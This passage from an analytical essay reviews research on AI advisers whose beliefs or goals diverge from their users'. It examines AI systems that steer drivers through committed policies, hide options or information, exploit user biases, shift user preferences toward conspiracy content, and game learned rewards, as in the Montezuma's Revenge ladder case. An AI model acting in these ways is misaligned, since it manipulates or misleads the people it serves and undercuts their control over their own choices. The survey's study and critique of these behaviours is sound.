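Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), call this the helper-AI problem. An AI and a human share a reward function and a discount factor but have different transition probabilities. The AI has the correct ones, and the human plans with her own. The same pair of policies can therefore have two returns: $u_1$ by the AI's model and $u_2$ by the human's. The AI commits to a policy $\pi_A$ at the start. The human observes it and responds with the policy that is best by her model. The AI's problem is to find

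$$\max_{\pi_A}\; u_1\big(\pi_A,\, \pi_H^*(\pi_A)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_H^*(\pi_A) = \arg\max_{\pi_H} u_2(\pi_A, \pi_H)$$

This AI acts directly and the human can override it, whereas an adviser only recommends actions. But an adviser that can predict which recommendations the human will refuse faces much the same problem.

Suppose a trip is worth 10 in the fast lane, 7 in the middle lane and 4 in the slow lane, before counting accidents. An accident subtracts 200. Its true probability is 0.2% in the fast lane, 0.1% in the middle lane and zero in the slow lane, so the expected values of the lanes are 9.6, 6.8 and 4. The driver overestimates the probability of an accident by a factor of 25, so she values the lanes at 0, 2 and 4. The effort of taking over from the car subtracts 3 for her.

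If the car chooses the fast lane, she takes over and moves to the slow lane, because 4 − 3 is better than 0. The trip is then worth 1, less than the 4 she would have had by driving herself. If the car chooses the middle lane, she doesn't take over, because 2 is better than 1, and the trip is worth 6.8. The car can do better if she has to decide whether to take over before she sees which lane it picks. It can commit to choosing the fast lane slightly less than half the time and the middle lane otherwise, which keeps her from taking over and averages almost 8.2.

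The algorithm that Dimitrakakis and colleagues propose works backwards from the last period. In each state s, it takes each action h open to the human and looks for probabilities p(a) over the AI's own actions that would lead her to choose h:

$$\max_{p}\sum_a p(a)\,Q_1(s,a,h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,Q_2(s,a,h) \ge \sum_a p(a)\,Q_2(s,a,h')\ \text{ for every } h'$$

$Q_1$ is the expected return, under the AI's model, from taking the two actions now and continuing from there. $Q_2$ is the same return under the human's model. The constraint requires the human to prefer h according to her own beliefs. Each of these problems is linear, so it is easy to solve, and the algorithm keeps the solution with the highest true return.

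The result is only approximately optimal. The human's current action depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the best policy may depend on both the history and the present state. This complication didn't arise for a person who followed advice with a fixed probability. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations of 100 steps with λ = 0.95. In the first, set on a highway with several lanes, the human overestimates the chance of an accident. In the second, the players look for food and maintain a shelter on a 5 by 5 grid, and the human misjudges how likely things are to go wrong. In both, the human could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so. The steering policies earned considerably more than an AI that assumed the human's model was correct, and more than the human's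 own policy. Random policies did slightly better than deterministic ones. The researchers plot these gains as curves, without a single summary figure. When the penalty for overriding was small, the AI that ignored the human's beliefs did worse than it would have by adopting her mistaken policy, for the same reason as the car that keeps choosing the fast lane.

They also prove a limit on how much such an AI can lose, which grows with the largest difference between the two models and with 1/(1 − λ)². With λ = 0.95, the second factor is 400, but rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 20, so the limit is informative only if the two models are nearly identical.

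All of this assumes that the AI is right and knows what the human believes. The strawberry manager who had seen the festival poster was better informed than the software. If the software had steered her towards 20 boxes, it would have cost her money even though it shared her goal. The simulated returns came closer to the ideal as overrides became more expensive, but this is to be expected when the AI is assumed to be right. If the human were right, the same cost would discourage her from correcting the AI.

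Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove that any two-player stochastic game, even one with conflicting rewards, can be efficiently converted into a game where the players share one reward function and each player has their own beliefs. Differences in belief can therefore produce any behaviour that differences in goals can. The manager who counted an evening of unloading as a loss of 170 valued 60 boxes at 70 on a busy day. A manager who cared only about profit, but believed that 17 boxes of every large delivery arrive crushed, would also value them at 70 and order 20. Evidence about the condition of the boxes could change the second manager's order but not the first's. So a shared reward function implies very little about how two parties will treat each other unless there is some limit on how far their beliefs can differ.

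### When a user rejects good advice

A new adviser usually doesn't know what its user is trying to achieve or where her thinking goes wrong. De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023) describes an adviser that has to infer both while it helps. "Zero-shot" means that it has no earlier record of her working on the problem. It makes recommendations of the form "have you considered doing a?", where a is an action, and the user decides whether to follow them.

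In their model of the user, she first picks the action a that looks good to her, with some random error. She then compares it with the recommended action a′ and switches with probability

$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]}}$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the return she expects, which may rest on a mistaken view of the problem, and κ measures how reliably she picks the option that looks better. With κ = 1, she switches 88% of the time if the advice looks better by 2, and 12% of the time if it looks worse by 2. She is therefore likely to reject sound advice if her mistake makes it look bad.

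Like Dieckow and Murena's assistant, the adviser updates the probabilities of its hypotheses about the user after each of her actions, but its hypotheses also cover her reward function. To plan, it repeatedly samples a hypothetical user according to those probabilities and simulates her responses to a series of recommendations to estimate each recommendation's value. Planning this way also gives it a reason to make recommendations that different kinds of user would respond to differently, because the responses help it infer which kind of user it is advising.

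De Peuter and Kaski tried this on two tasks with simulated users. In the first, a user plans a day trip of at most 12 hours by choosing among 100 sights, each with a location, a price and some of 20 possible topics. About half of the users had an *anchoring bias*, meaning that they refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. They compared the adviser with automated systems that first learned the user's preferences, by watching her or by asking her to compare trips, and then planned for her. Over 75 runs, users with the adviser had significantly better trips than those with any of the automated systems, once they had taken at least 18 actions. After 11 interactions, the adviser, which inferred whether a user had the bias, also did significantly better than two modified versions, one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody did.

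In the second task, the user manages stocks of three products for 50 periods. She plans with a single figure for demand, which is too high if she is an optimist and too low if she is a pessimist. Over 20 runs, she earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with the adviser. The best automated system that had to learn her goal earned 165.6. Her result with the adviser was close to the 187.6 earned by an automated system given the true reward function from the start. However, she had to act in every period to achieve this. For someone willing to take only a few actions, automating straight away using general assumptions worked better.

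De Peuter and Kaski attribute most of the advantage to the user's ability to refuse. An automated system that misjudges her goal carries out its mistakes, whereas she can ignore a bad recommendation. This protection fails if her bias makes bad advice attractive. The experiments also favoured the adviser, because the simulated users behaved according to the same kind of model that it used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that nobody is likely to have a perfect model of a real person.

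What the designers call a bias may be a preference, as with the landmarks in Dieckow and Murena's simulation. For example, a traveller who won't add a museum 600 metres away may be avoiding the walk because of a bad knee. De Peuter and Kaski note that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found that an observer can't always separate a person's biases from her goals by behaviour alone.

De Peuter and Kaski also built a hybrid assistant that can change the trip directly as well as advise. It produced better trips than the automated systems from 8 interactions on, partly because it could add the distant museum that an anchored user would have refused, but the user gives up some control. They warn more generally that an assistant with an accurate model of a user's biases could exploit them to weaken the user's control.

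### Hiding information for the person's benefit

An assistant can work around a person's mistakes and still tell her everything. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant with exactly her goal would ever have reason to reduce what she can see. Their model is the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, except that each side receives only partial observations of the state. An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a strictly more informative signal. One signal is strictly more informative than another if she could reproduce the other from it by discarding or scrambling parts of it, but could not do the reverse.

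Suppose that the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations always determine what the assistant has observed. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then contains no interfering action, and that the human can take what she sees at face value. The proof replaces each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. If the human has no use for the extra information, she can ignore it and act as before.

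The result changes when the assistant knows something that the user doesn't. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses which version of a program to install from a list. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If one of three versions is compatible, she succeeds one time in three when she picks at random from the full list, and every time when the assistant leaves only the compatible version. They show that every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to remove entries, even though the user simply installs a version that she sees.

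If the assistant can send the human messages with enough room for everything it has observed, any such game has an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions. Even without messages, a user who knows how the assistant filters the list loses no information, because she can infer from each entry that the version is compatible. To capture this, Emmons and colleagues define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give strictly more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant is using. The paper proves that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense.

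That theorem allows the human to play any strategy, even an unnatural one. It is more troubling when she just chooses what she likes best at the moment. Suppose she picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later pick one for her next job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about who made the ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference. If both computers on offer have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her favourite maker. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of them appears to be a graphics machine, and her choice then reveals the preference that matters more. In the paper's example, a good match is worth 1 on the first job and 10 on the second. If the assistant starts with even odds, the information raises her average payoff on the second job by 5, while getting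 it lowers her payoff on the first by at most 1.

She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, picking the first machine to signal that she prefers graphics processors and the second to signal the opposite, regardless of who made them. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the human gives up her immediate preference in this way or the assistant interferes, both in its actions and in its policy as a whole. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send her messages, because she has the missing information. If both can send messages, however, every game has an optimal pair in which she acts on her immediate preferences and takes her observations at face value, and the assistant doesn't interfere. In this game, she can tell it which kind of machine she prefers. Emmons and colleagues point out that asking her before every decision would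 be cumbersome, so the incentive to interfere may return in practice.

Their simplest numerical example concerns human error. A user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 7 or 1 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a long manual page, which gives the better setting and its value, or a short summary, which gives only the better setting. She chooses by the same kind of rule as the user in De Peuter and Kaski's model, with κ = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the options look close in value.

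After reading the long page, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. After the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average as far as she knows, and she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time. Her expected rewards are

$$\text{long page:}\quad \tfrac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+1}+\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.862 \qquad\quad \text{summary:}\quad 4\cdot\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+1}\approx 3.928$$

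The assistant should therefore show her the summary, even though the long page contains everything in it and more. Emmons and colleagues generalise this by showing that for every positive κ, there is a game in which neither side has private information but every optimal arrangement requires interference. The effect in this example is small, less than 2% of the reward, and it reverses if κ is below about 0.77. It also depends on a debatable feature of the choice rule. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long document, but the calculation does not include the page's length. The user makes more mistakes only because she learns that little is at stake, so those mistakes do her little harm.

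They also simulated a game in which the human picks one of five products, and each side may know things about the products that the other doesn't. The assistant can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information and she chose perfectly based on what she saw, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. Hiding products became more useful the more the assistant knew that she didn't. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for her.

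### Whether such advice misleads

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy, or has well-calibrated probabilities about which policy it is using, can still assign accurate probabilities to the states of the world. She is less certain than she could be, but she has no false beliefs. Real users rarely know that much about their software. A user who thinks the filtered list is complete will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable.

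The left/right example has a similar problem. The adviser recommends the safe option to a user with θ = 0.4 because it expects her to ignore the recommendation she would have to follow to benefit from the better option.

This is arguably just sound planning. The adviser is pursuing her goal and keeping her out of a position that she would probably handle badly. A doctor does the same by prescribing a simple course of tablets because the patient would abandon a more demanding one, and few patients would feel deceived. The recommendation is literally the best next step, since no other first move has a higher expected return given how she will behave afterwards. There is also some evidence that people benefit from such advice. Dimitrakakis and colleagues cite experiments by Elmalech and colleagues (2015) in which people with an incorrect model of a one-off game did better when an AI took their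 expectations into account in its advice.

On the other hand, people usually hear a recommendation as a statement about the options. A user who hears "go left" will probably conclude that going right is worse, when going right is actually worth twice as much to anyone who completes it. She may carry that false belief into other decisions or pass it on. The advice also keeps the adviser's prediction from being tested. As long as she keeps going left, she never reaches the second choice, so neither of them finds out whether she would have listened there.

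Whether the adviser misleads the user depends largely on how it words its recommendation. If it says only "this is best", the claim is true of the next step but false of the whole plan, and the user can't tell which is meant. She is misled if she takes it as a ranking of the plans, even if the adviser means well. If it says "given what you are likely to do next, this is best", the claim is true whenever the prediction is right. This wording also tells her that there may be a better plan for someone who would behave differently, so she can dispute the prediction or decide to act differently.

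The fuller statement can leave her worse off. Suppose the adviser explains both paths and she still goes right. If she is no more likely than before to follow the second recommendation, she would have been better off with the bare instruction to go left. The explanation helps her only if it raises that probability above one half. The models above offer little help in predicting which will happen. Dimitrakakis and colleagues hold the human's beliefs fixed, and De Peuter and Kaski leave to future work advice that includes information meant to convince the user.

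Most of the other cases become easier once the assistant can describe what it is doing. A list headed "compatible versions" works as well as an unlabelled one and misleads nobody. The short summary is already true, and the user can ask for the long page. The altered display of computers would stop working if it were labelled honestly, because a user who knew that the graphics machine was imaginary would no longer be choosing between real machines. But she could still say which one she would prefer, and she has good reason to answer truthfully because the assistant shares her goal. The car could tell the driver that it is using the middle lane only because it expects her to take over in the fast one. She might then ask for the accident figures, and if she believed them, the trip would be worth 9.6 to her instead of 6.8.

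Some objections remain even when an assistant is honest. It could tell the shopper that it had hidden four of the five products because she chooses badly. She would have no false beliefs about what it had done, but she might still object that the choice was hers.

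## How the two objectives can come apart

An adviser and a decision maker whose objectives differ usually still care about many of the same outcomes, but disagree about how much each one matters, how soon it must happen or who should benefit.

### Different weights on the same outcomes

Many rewards combine several outcomes in a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here the x's are outcomes such as shipping cost or effort, and the w's are weights that set how much each one counts. Two parties can agree on the outcomes and how to measure them but use different weights.

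A warehouse packer, for example, may be able to fit an order into either of two boxes. The small box costs 1.00 to ship and takes a minute to pack, while the large one costs 1.40 and takes half a minute. The small box is better if a minute of packing is valued at less than the break-even price of 0.80. The firm values the minute at the wage of 0.30, which makes the small box better, at 1.30 against 1.55. A packer at the end of a long shift might value it at 1.00, which makes the large box better, at 1.90 against 2.00. The firm and the packer agree on any order where one box is both cheaper and quicker, or where the break-even price lies outside the range from 0.30 to 1.00. An adviser with the firm's weights could therefore satisfy the packer on most orders.

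Weights are harder to separate when one outcome also helps produce another. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention doctors who group similar tasks together to spare themselves mental effort, which may reduce their long-term productivity. But a less tired doctor may also make fewer mistakes, which the hospital also values. Her habit could reflect a private weight on effort, a better understanding of how to reach the hospital's goal, or a shorter time horizon.

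### Different time horizons

Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 now or 16 after five periods. With a discount factor of λ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 16 × 0.95⁵, or about 12.4 today, so waiting is better. With λ = 0.85, it is worth about 7.1, so taking the 10 is better. The break-even value is about 0.91. An adviser with λ = 0.95 will tell a person with λ = 0.85 to wait, which is bad advice by her standard, even though they agree about what each reward is worth when it arrives.

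A discount factor is meaningful only when the length of a period is specified. A reward a year away keeps 54% of its value at a factor of 0.95 per month, but almost none at 0.95 per day. A designer who switched a system from monthly to daily decisions without adjusting the discount factor λ would change the system's objective, probably by accident.

Designers can also limit how many periods a system takes into account. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender system that can show a user clickbait, which earns more engagement now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks one period ahead always shows clickbait, and one that looks further ahead doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

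A person's own discounting may also be inconsistent. With a constant λ, postponing two rewards by the same amount of time multiplies both values by the same number, so it never changes which reward is better. Many people do change their minds in such cases. Psychologists often describe this behavior with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Suppose a person values a reward x that is t periods away at x/(1 + 0.2t). Offered 10 now or 16 after five periods, she values the later reward at 8 and takes the 10. But if both rewards are ten periods further away, she values them at 3.3 and 4 and plans to wait for the 16. She will change her mind once the smaller reward is a little over three periods away, even if she has learned nothing new.

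No single λ matches her choices at both times. An adviser with λ = 0.95 agrees with her while she is planning and disagrees with her when the 10 is within reach, while one with λ = 0.85 does the opposite. The shared-objective assumption gives her only one ranking, so it doesn't determine whether the adviser should follow her preference when planning or her preference when the 10 is within reach.

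Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The first request should count for more if she made it to protect herself from a craving she foresaw, but the second should if she has since recovered or reconsidered. An adviser has an easier task than an assistant that places the order, because it can remind her of her earlier request and let her decide, though it still has to choose which meal to recommend.

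### Reward mistaken for long-run value

Designers often fit a system's reward function to people's choices, but those choices can be ambiguous. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should suggest vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a system treats a means, such as eating vegetables, as an end in itself.

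Their formal distinction is between the *reward* r(s), which a state gives immediately, and its *value* V(s), which also includes what the state is likely to lead to. They judge policies by average reward per period and write r\* for the best average that any policy can achieve. The value of a state is then the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed or fall short of that average under the best policy:

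$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(r(S_t) - r^{*}\big)\;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

(Strictly, this is the limit of a discounted sum as the discount factor approaches 1.) A learned reward function $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it is a mixture of the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\eta)\,r + \eta\,V$$

The degree of conflation η is above 0 and at most 1.

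Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. The "common" state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε of reaching the "instrumental goal" in each period. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. In the extended version of their paper, they show that always moving on is the best policy and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per period. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, that is about 1.12.

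For these numbers, the table shows the rewards, the values measured from the common state, and a learned reward function with η = 0.2.

| State | Reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The terminal goal still has by far the highest learned reward, so the learned rewards look reasonable, but an agent that maximises them stays at the instrumental goal for ever. The person's true reward there is −1 per period, the worst average possible. Staying there earns the agent a learned reward of 2.6 in every period. Moving on earns it 19.8 once, but it then waits 15 periods on average to leave the common state, so its learned reward averages only about 1.3 per period.

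With these numbers, the failure begins at η ≈ 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it begins at η ≈ 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the same failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A common method of learning rewards can produce such a mixture. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider the state in which a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player whose only goal is to win, but who prefers a sequence that captures the opponent's queen because it improves her chances of winning. If the clips being compared each show a single step from the same state, and people choose according to reward plus the value of the final state, then with enough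 data the algorithm learns the value function and treats it as the reward. This is the extreme case, η = 1, while longer clips give a mixture.

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the person's choices, one for the reward and one for the future she expects. The second function can account for her mistaken beliefs. For example, if she wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that leaving a grid on the left brings it back on the right, near the treasure, she will prefer clips in which the robot moves left. An algorithm that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the left edge, while theirs can infer that she expects the robot to reach the treasure that way. They prove that their method recovers her goals under certain conditions on her preferences. In the later paper, however, Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation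 may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight mixture is harmful.

Marklund and colleagues point to a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, it rewards the agent for an increase in value and penalizes it for a decrease, so staying at the instrumental goal adds no further reward.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and states with high value but poor reward are easy to stay in. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on a learned reward function for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key that completes the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with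 obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, so a reward function learned from therapists' judgements would probably score it highly. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward. The system might therefore recommend one-minute exercises, which would look like sound treatment each time, indefinitely.

### Whose objective it is

The advice is often meant to benefit someone other than the person who receives it. In their medical example, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the doctor shares the patient's objective. The hospital that buys the software and the company that supplies it may have other objectives.

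Suppose a doctor must decide whether to send a patient home today or tomorrow. Another night in hospital would lower his risk of readmission from 15% to 5%. The patient counts a readmission as a loss of 50 and the extra night as a loss of 3, so staying is worth 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 2 to him. The hospital counts a readmission as a loss of 40 and the use of a bed as a loss of 8, so staying is worth 0.1 × 40 − 8 = −4 to the hospital. The doctor uses the patient's figures but subtracts 1 for her own extra work, so staying is worth 1 to her.

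Software that maximises the hospital's return will recommend discharge. It shares the hospital's objective but not the doctor's or the patient's, and the hospital will record the doctor's justified refusals as poor adherence. If the supplier earned a fee for every recommendation that doctors accepted, it would have a reason to make the software recommend another night. That would be the right advice for the patient, but only because this doctor wants what is best for him. If the doctor were in a hurry to clear the ward, the same software would recommend discharge.

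Immorlica and colleagues describe two ways a provider's choices can make an AI consultant's objective differ from its user's. One is to optimise the system for how helpful its answers seem during the conversation, rather than for whether they lead the user to a good decision. This may favour answers that overemphasise a surprising feature of some option. They construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such a system, even though everything it tells her is accurate. Asking users to judge the advice after they have acted on it might avoid this problem.

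The two objectives can also diverge when the provider adds a penalty to steer the system away from certain outputs. If the user states her preferences as u′ and the penalty is γ, the system looks for the option with the highest u′ − γ. A user who knew γ exactly could cancel it by stating u + γ instead of her true preferences u. But if she doesn't know which options are available, misstating her preferences may leave her with a poor one. The penalty may still serve a good purpose, such as protecting other people, so a gap between the adviser's objective and the user's isn't always a defect.

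### Goals that change under advice

Advice can also change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues model this with a *dynamic reward MDP*, in which each period has a world state s and a cognitive state φ (the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions). Each φ has its own reward function $R_\varphi$, and the AI's action can affect both the next s and the next φ. They call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

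In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time accepts the initial loss if it plans at least three periods ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is a gain. They prove a more general version of this for a class of problems with two possible reward functions. If changing a person's preferences would give her a higher long-run average reward than she could ever achieve without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

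At each moment, this system's objective matches Bob's ratings. A shared objective therefore does little to protect a person if the adviser can change her objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences also has problems. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although he will dislike the life once he has it. So relying on a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change them.

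Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Which judgements count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each period | The AI makes her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | The AI may do anything that leaves her approving |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | The AI keeps her to old views, or into a life she dislikes |
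| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each period, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for one period | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of her | Someone has to choose the version |
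| Unambiguous benefit | Those of every version she could become, none of which may lose | Often only inaction qualifies |

The right choice can't be determined from the mathematics alone. The numbers in Bob's case could equally apply to a patient who hates physiotherapy exercises at first and later values them, and few people would object to advice that brought about that change. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, and that it is clear what doing nothing would mean for the AI. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often real systems change people in these ways. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

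### Whether there is a single long-term reward to share

A more basic criticism is that people may have no long-term reward function for an adviser to share. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that such a function could represent everything a person values.

A person's objective and an AI adviser's can diverge because some values lack a common scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better. She isn't indifferent either, because if she were, a small bonus such as free removal costs would settle the choice. Reward functions can't represent this because they assign each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that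 people do have such incomplete preferences. An adviser with a complete ranking might consistently steer people towards one career or country before they had formed any preference between them.

A standard reward function scores each step using only the current state. Whether it is good to visit a friend on Friday may depend on a promise made on Monday, so the designer has to realise that the promise matters and include it in the state.

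Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context and over time. When people compare AI outputs for training, they usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions, which doesn't show what would be good for the user's life as a whole. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that a deployed model optimises for a fixed snapshot of preferences while its users keep changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests that such standards may sometimes override preferences. The proposal leaves open who would settle disputes about the standards, and a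 user might reasonably object to an adviser that overrode her preferences for the sake of its role.

Defenders of reward functions can reply that these functions are only approximations for a limited task. A shop owner doesn't need to know how she weighs freedom against security to decide how many units to order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They think a single reward function can be appropriate in narrow contexts without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They add that the system should also be limited in scope, so that errors in its reward function don't have effects far beyond the task.

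The reply works best when the person accepts a rate for trading one outcome against another, the task ends before her preferences change much, and the advice itself doesn't change them. Reordering stock, choosing a box, replacing a machine and picking a route usually meet these conditions. Medical treatment meets them only sometimes. The patient model described earlier puts survival and the burden of treatment on one scale, and many patients would accept a scale like that for a routine infection, but perhaps not for the last months of life. The reply is weakest for choosing a career or a country to live in, and for therapy or coaching, where the purpose of the advice may be to change what the person wants.

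It also doesn't extend easily to an assistant that helps with many tasks over a long period. Suppose the assistant has a good reward function R(s, c) for every context c, such as a particular request, and maximises the total over time:

$$U = \sum_{t} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the assistant then has an incentive to create contexts where reward is easy to earn, for example by persuading the user to ask for simpler things. The assistant could give her exactly what she asked for each time while gradually changing what she asked for. They suggest giving the assistant preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of contexts. It would then try to do each task well without preferring one task to another, though they say it remains unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

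## What a rejected recommendation shows, and how an adviser can learn the goal

When someone rejects a recommendation, the rejection alone doesn't show why. She may distrust algorithms, know something the adviser doesn't, or have a different goal.

Suppose three strawberry shops use the same software. On each of 100 mornings, it gives a 70% chance of a busy day and recommends ordering 60 boxes. That order earns 240 on a busy day and loses 160 on a quiet one, for an average of 0.7 × 240 − 0.3 × 160 = 120, while 20 boxes earn 80. As forecast, 70 of the days are busy. Each manager follows the advice on 70 mornings and orders her usual 20 boxes on the other 30. Anna distrusts the software and ignores it at random. Bea knows from the cruise ship timetable which 30 days will be quiet. Clara has nobody to help her unload on 30 of the mornings, and she counts unloading a large delivery alone as a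 loss of 170. Busy days are equally likely whether or not she has help.

| Manager | Reason for refusing | Adherence level θ | Average profit | Average value to her | Value to her if she always complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Distrust | 0.7 | 108 | 108 | 120 |
| Bea | Better information | 0.7 | 192 | 192 | 120 |
| Clara | Different goal | 0.7 | 108 | 108 | 69 |

An adherence-aware model would treat all three alike, since they have the same θ and baseline. But pressing them to comply would help Anna, cost Bea 72 a day, and raise the profit of Clara's shop but leave Clara worse off.

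Further data can separate them. The accounts for the refused mornings don't help, because 20 boxes sell out whether the day is quiet or busy. But the other 70 mornings all turn out busy for Bea, compared with about 49 each for Anna and Clara. That leaves Anna and Clara, who have the same adherence level and the same profit. The staff rota would distinguish them, since Clara refuses only when she is alone. An experiment would be more convincing. If the owner paid someone to unload for a month, Clara's refusals should stop and Anna's should continue. The owner could also ask them, although Clara might find it easier to say that she had expected a quiet day.

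Distrust has several possible causes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review research on *algorithm aversion*, a general preference for relying on people instead of algorithms. In an experiment they cite by Logg and colleagues (2019), people, especially experts, tended to prefer their own judgement to advice from either an algorithm or another person. Someone this confident in her own judgement would not change her mind if the same forecast were presented as a colleague's. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) reduced aversion by giving people some control over the algorithm's output. If people refuse advice because they want a say in the decision, their reason is closer to a difference in goals than to doubt about the algorithm's accuracy.

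Distrust can also persist in someone perfectly rational. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a decision maker who must act, for example by taking a biopsy, to find out whether a machine was right. In some situations she never learns how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

### Overrides in shops, warehouses and hospitals

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool marked products for removal from particular stores, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the firm followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and let the merchants decide in the rest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.29. Their overrides reduced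 profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

Because the firm chose the stores at random, this is good evidence of how the overrides affected profit, but it is much weaker evidence of why merchants made them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take the result for growing products to suggest that merchants have a larger information advantage when the machine has little sales history. That is plausible, but an override here meant keeping a product, so a merchant who disliked removing products and knew nothing special about them might also do well with growing products and badly with declining ones. She might have a goal of her own, such as never sending a customer away without a part. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether merchants kept the growing products that went on to sell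 and gave up the ones that didn't.

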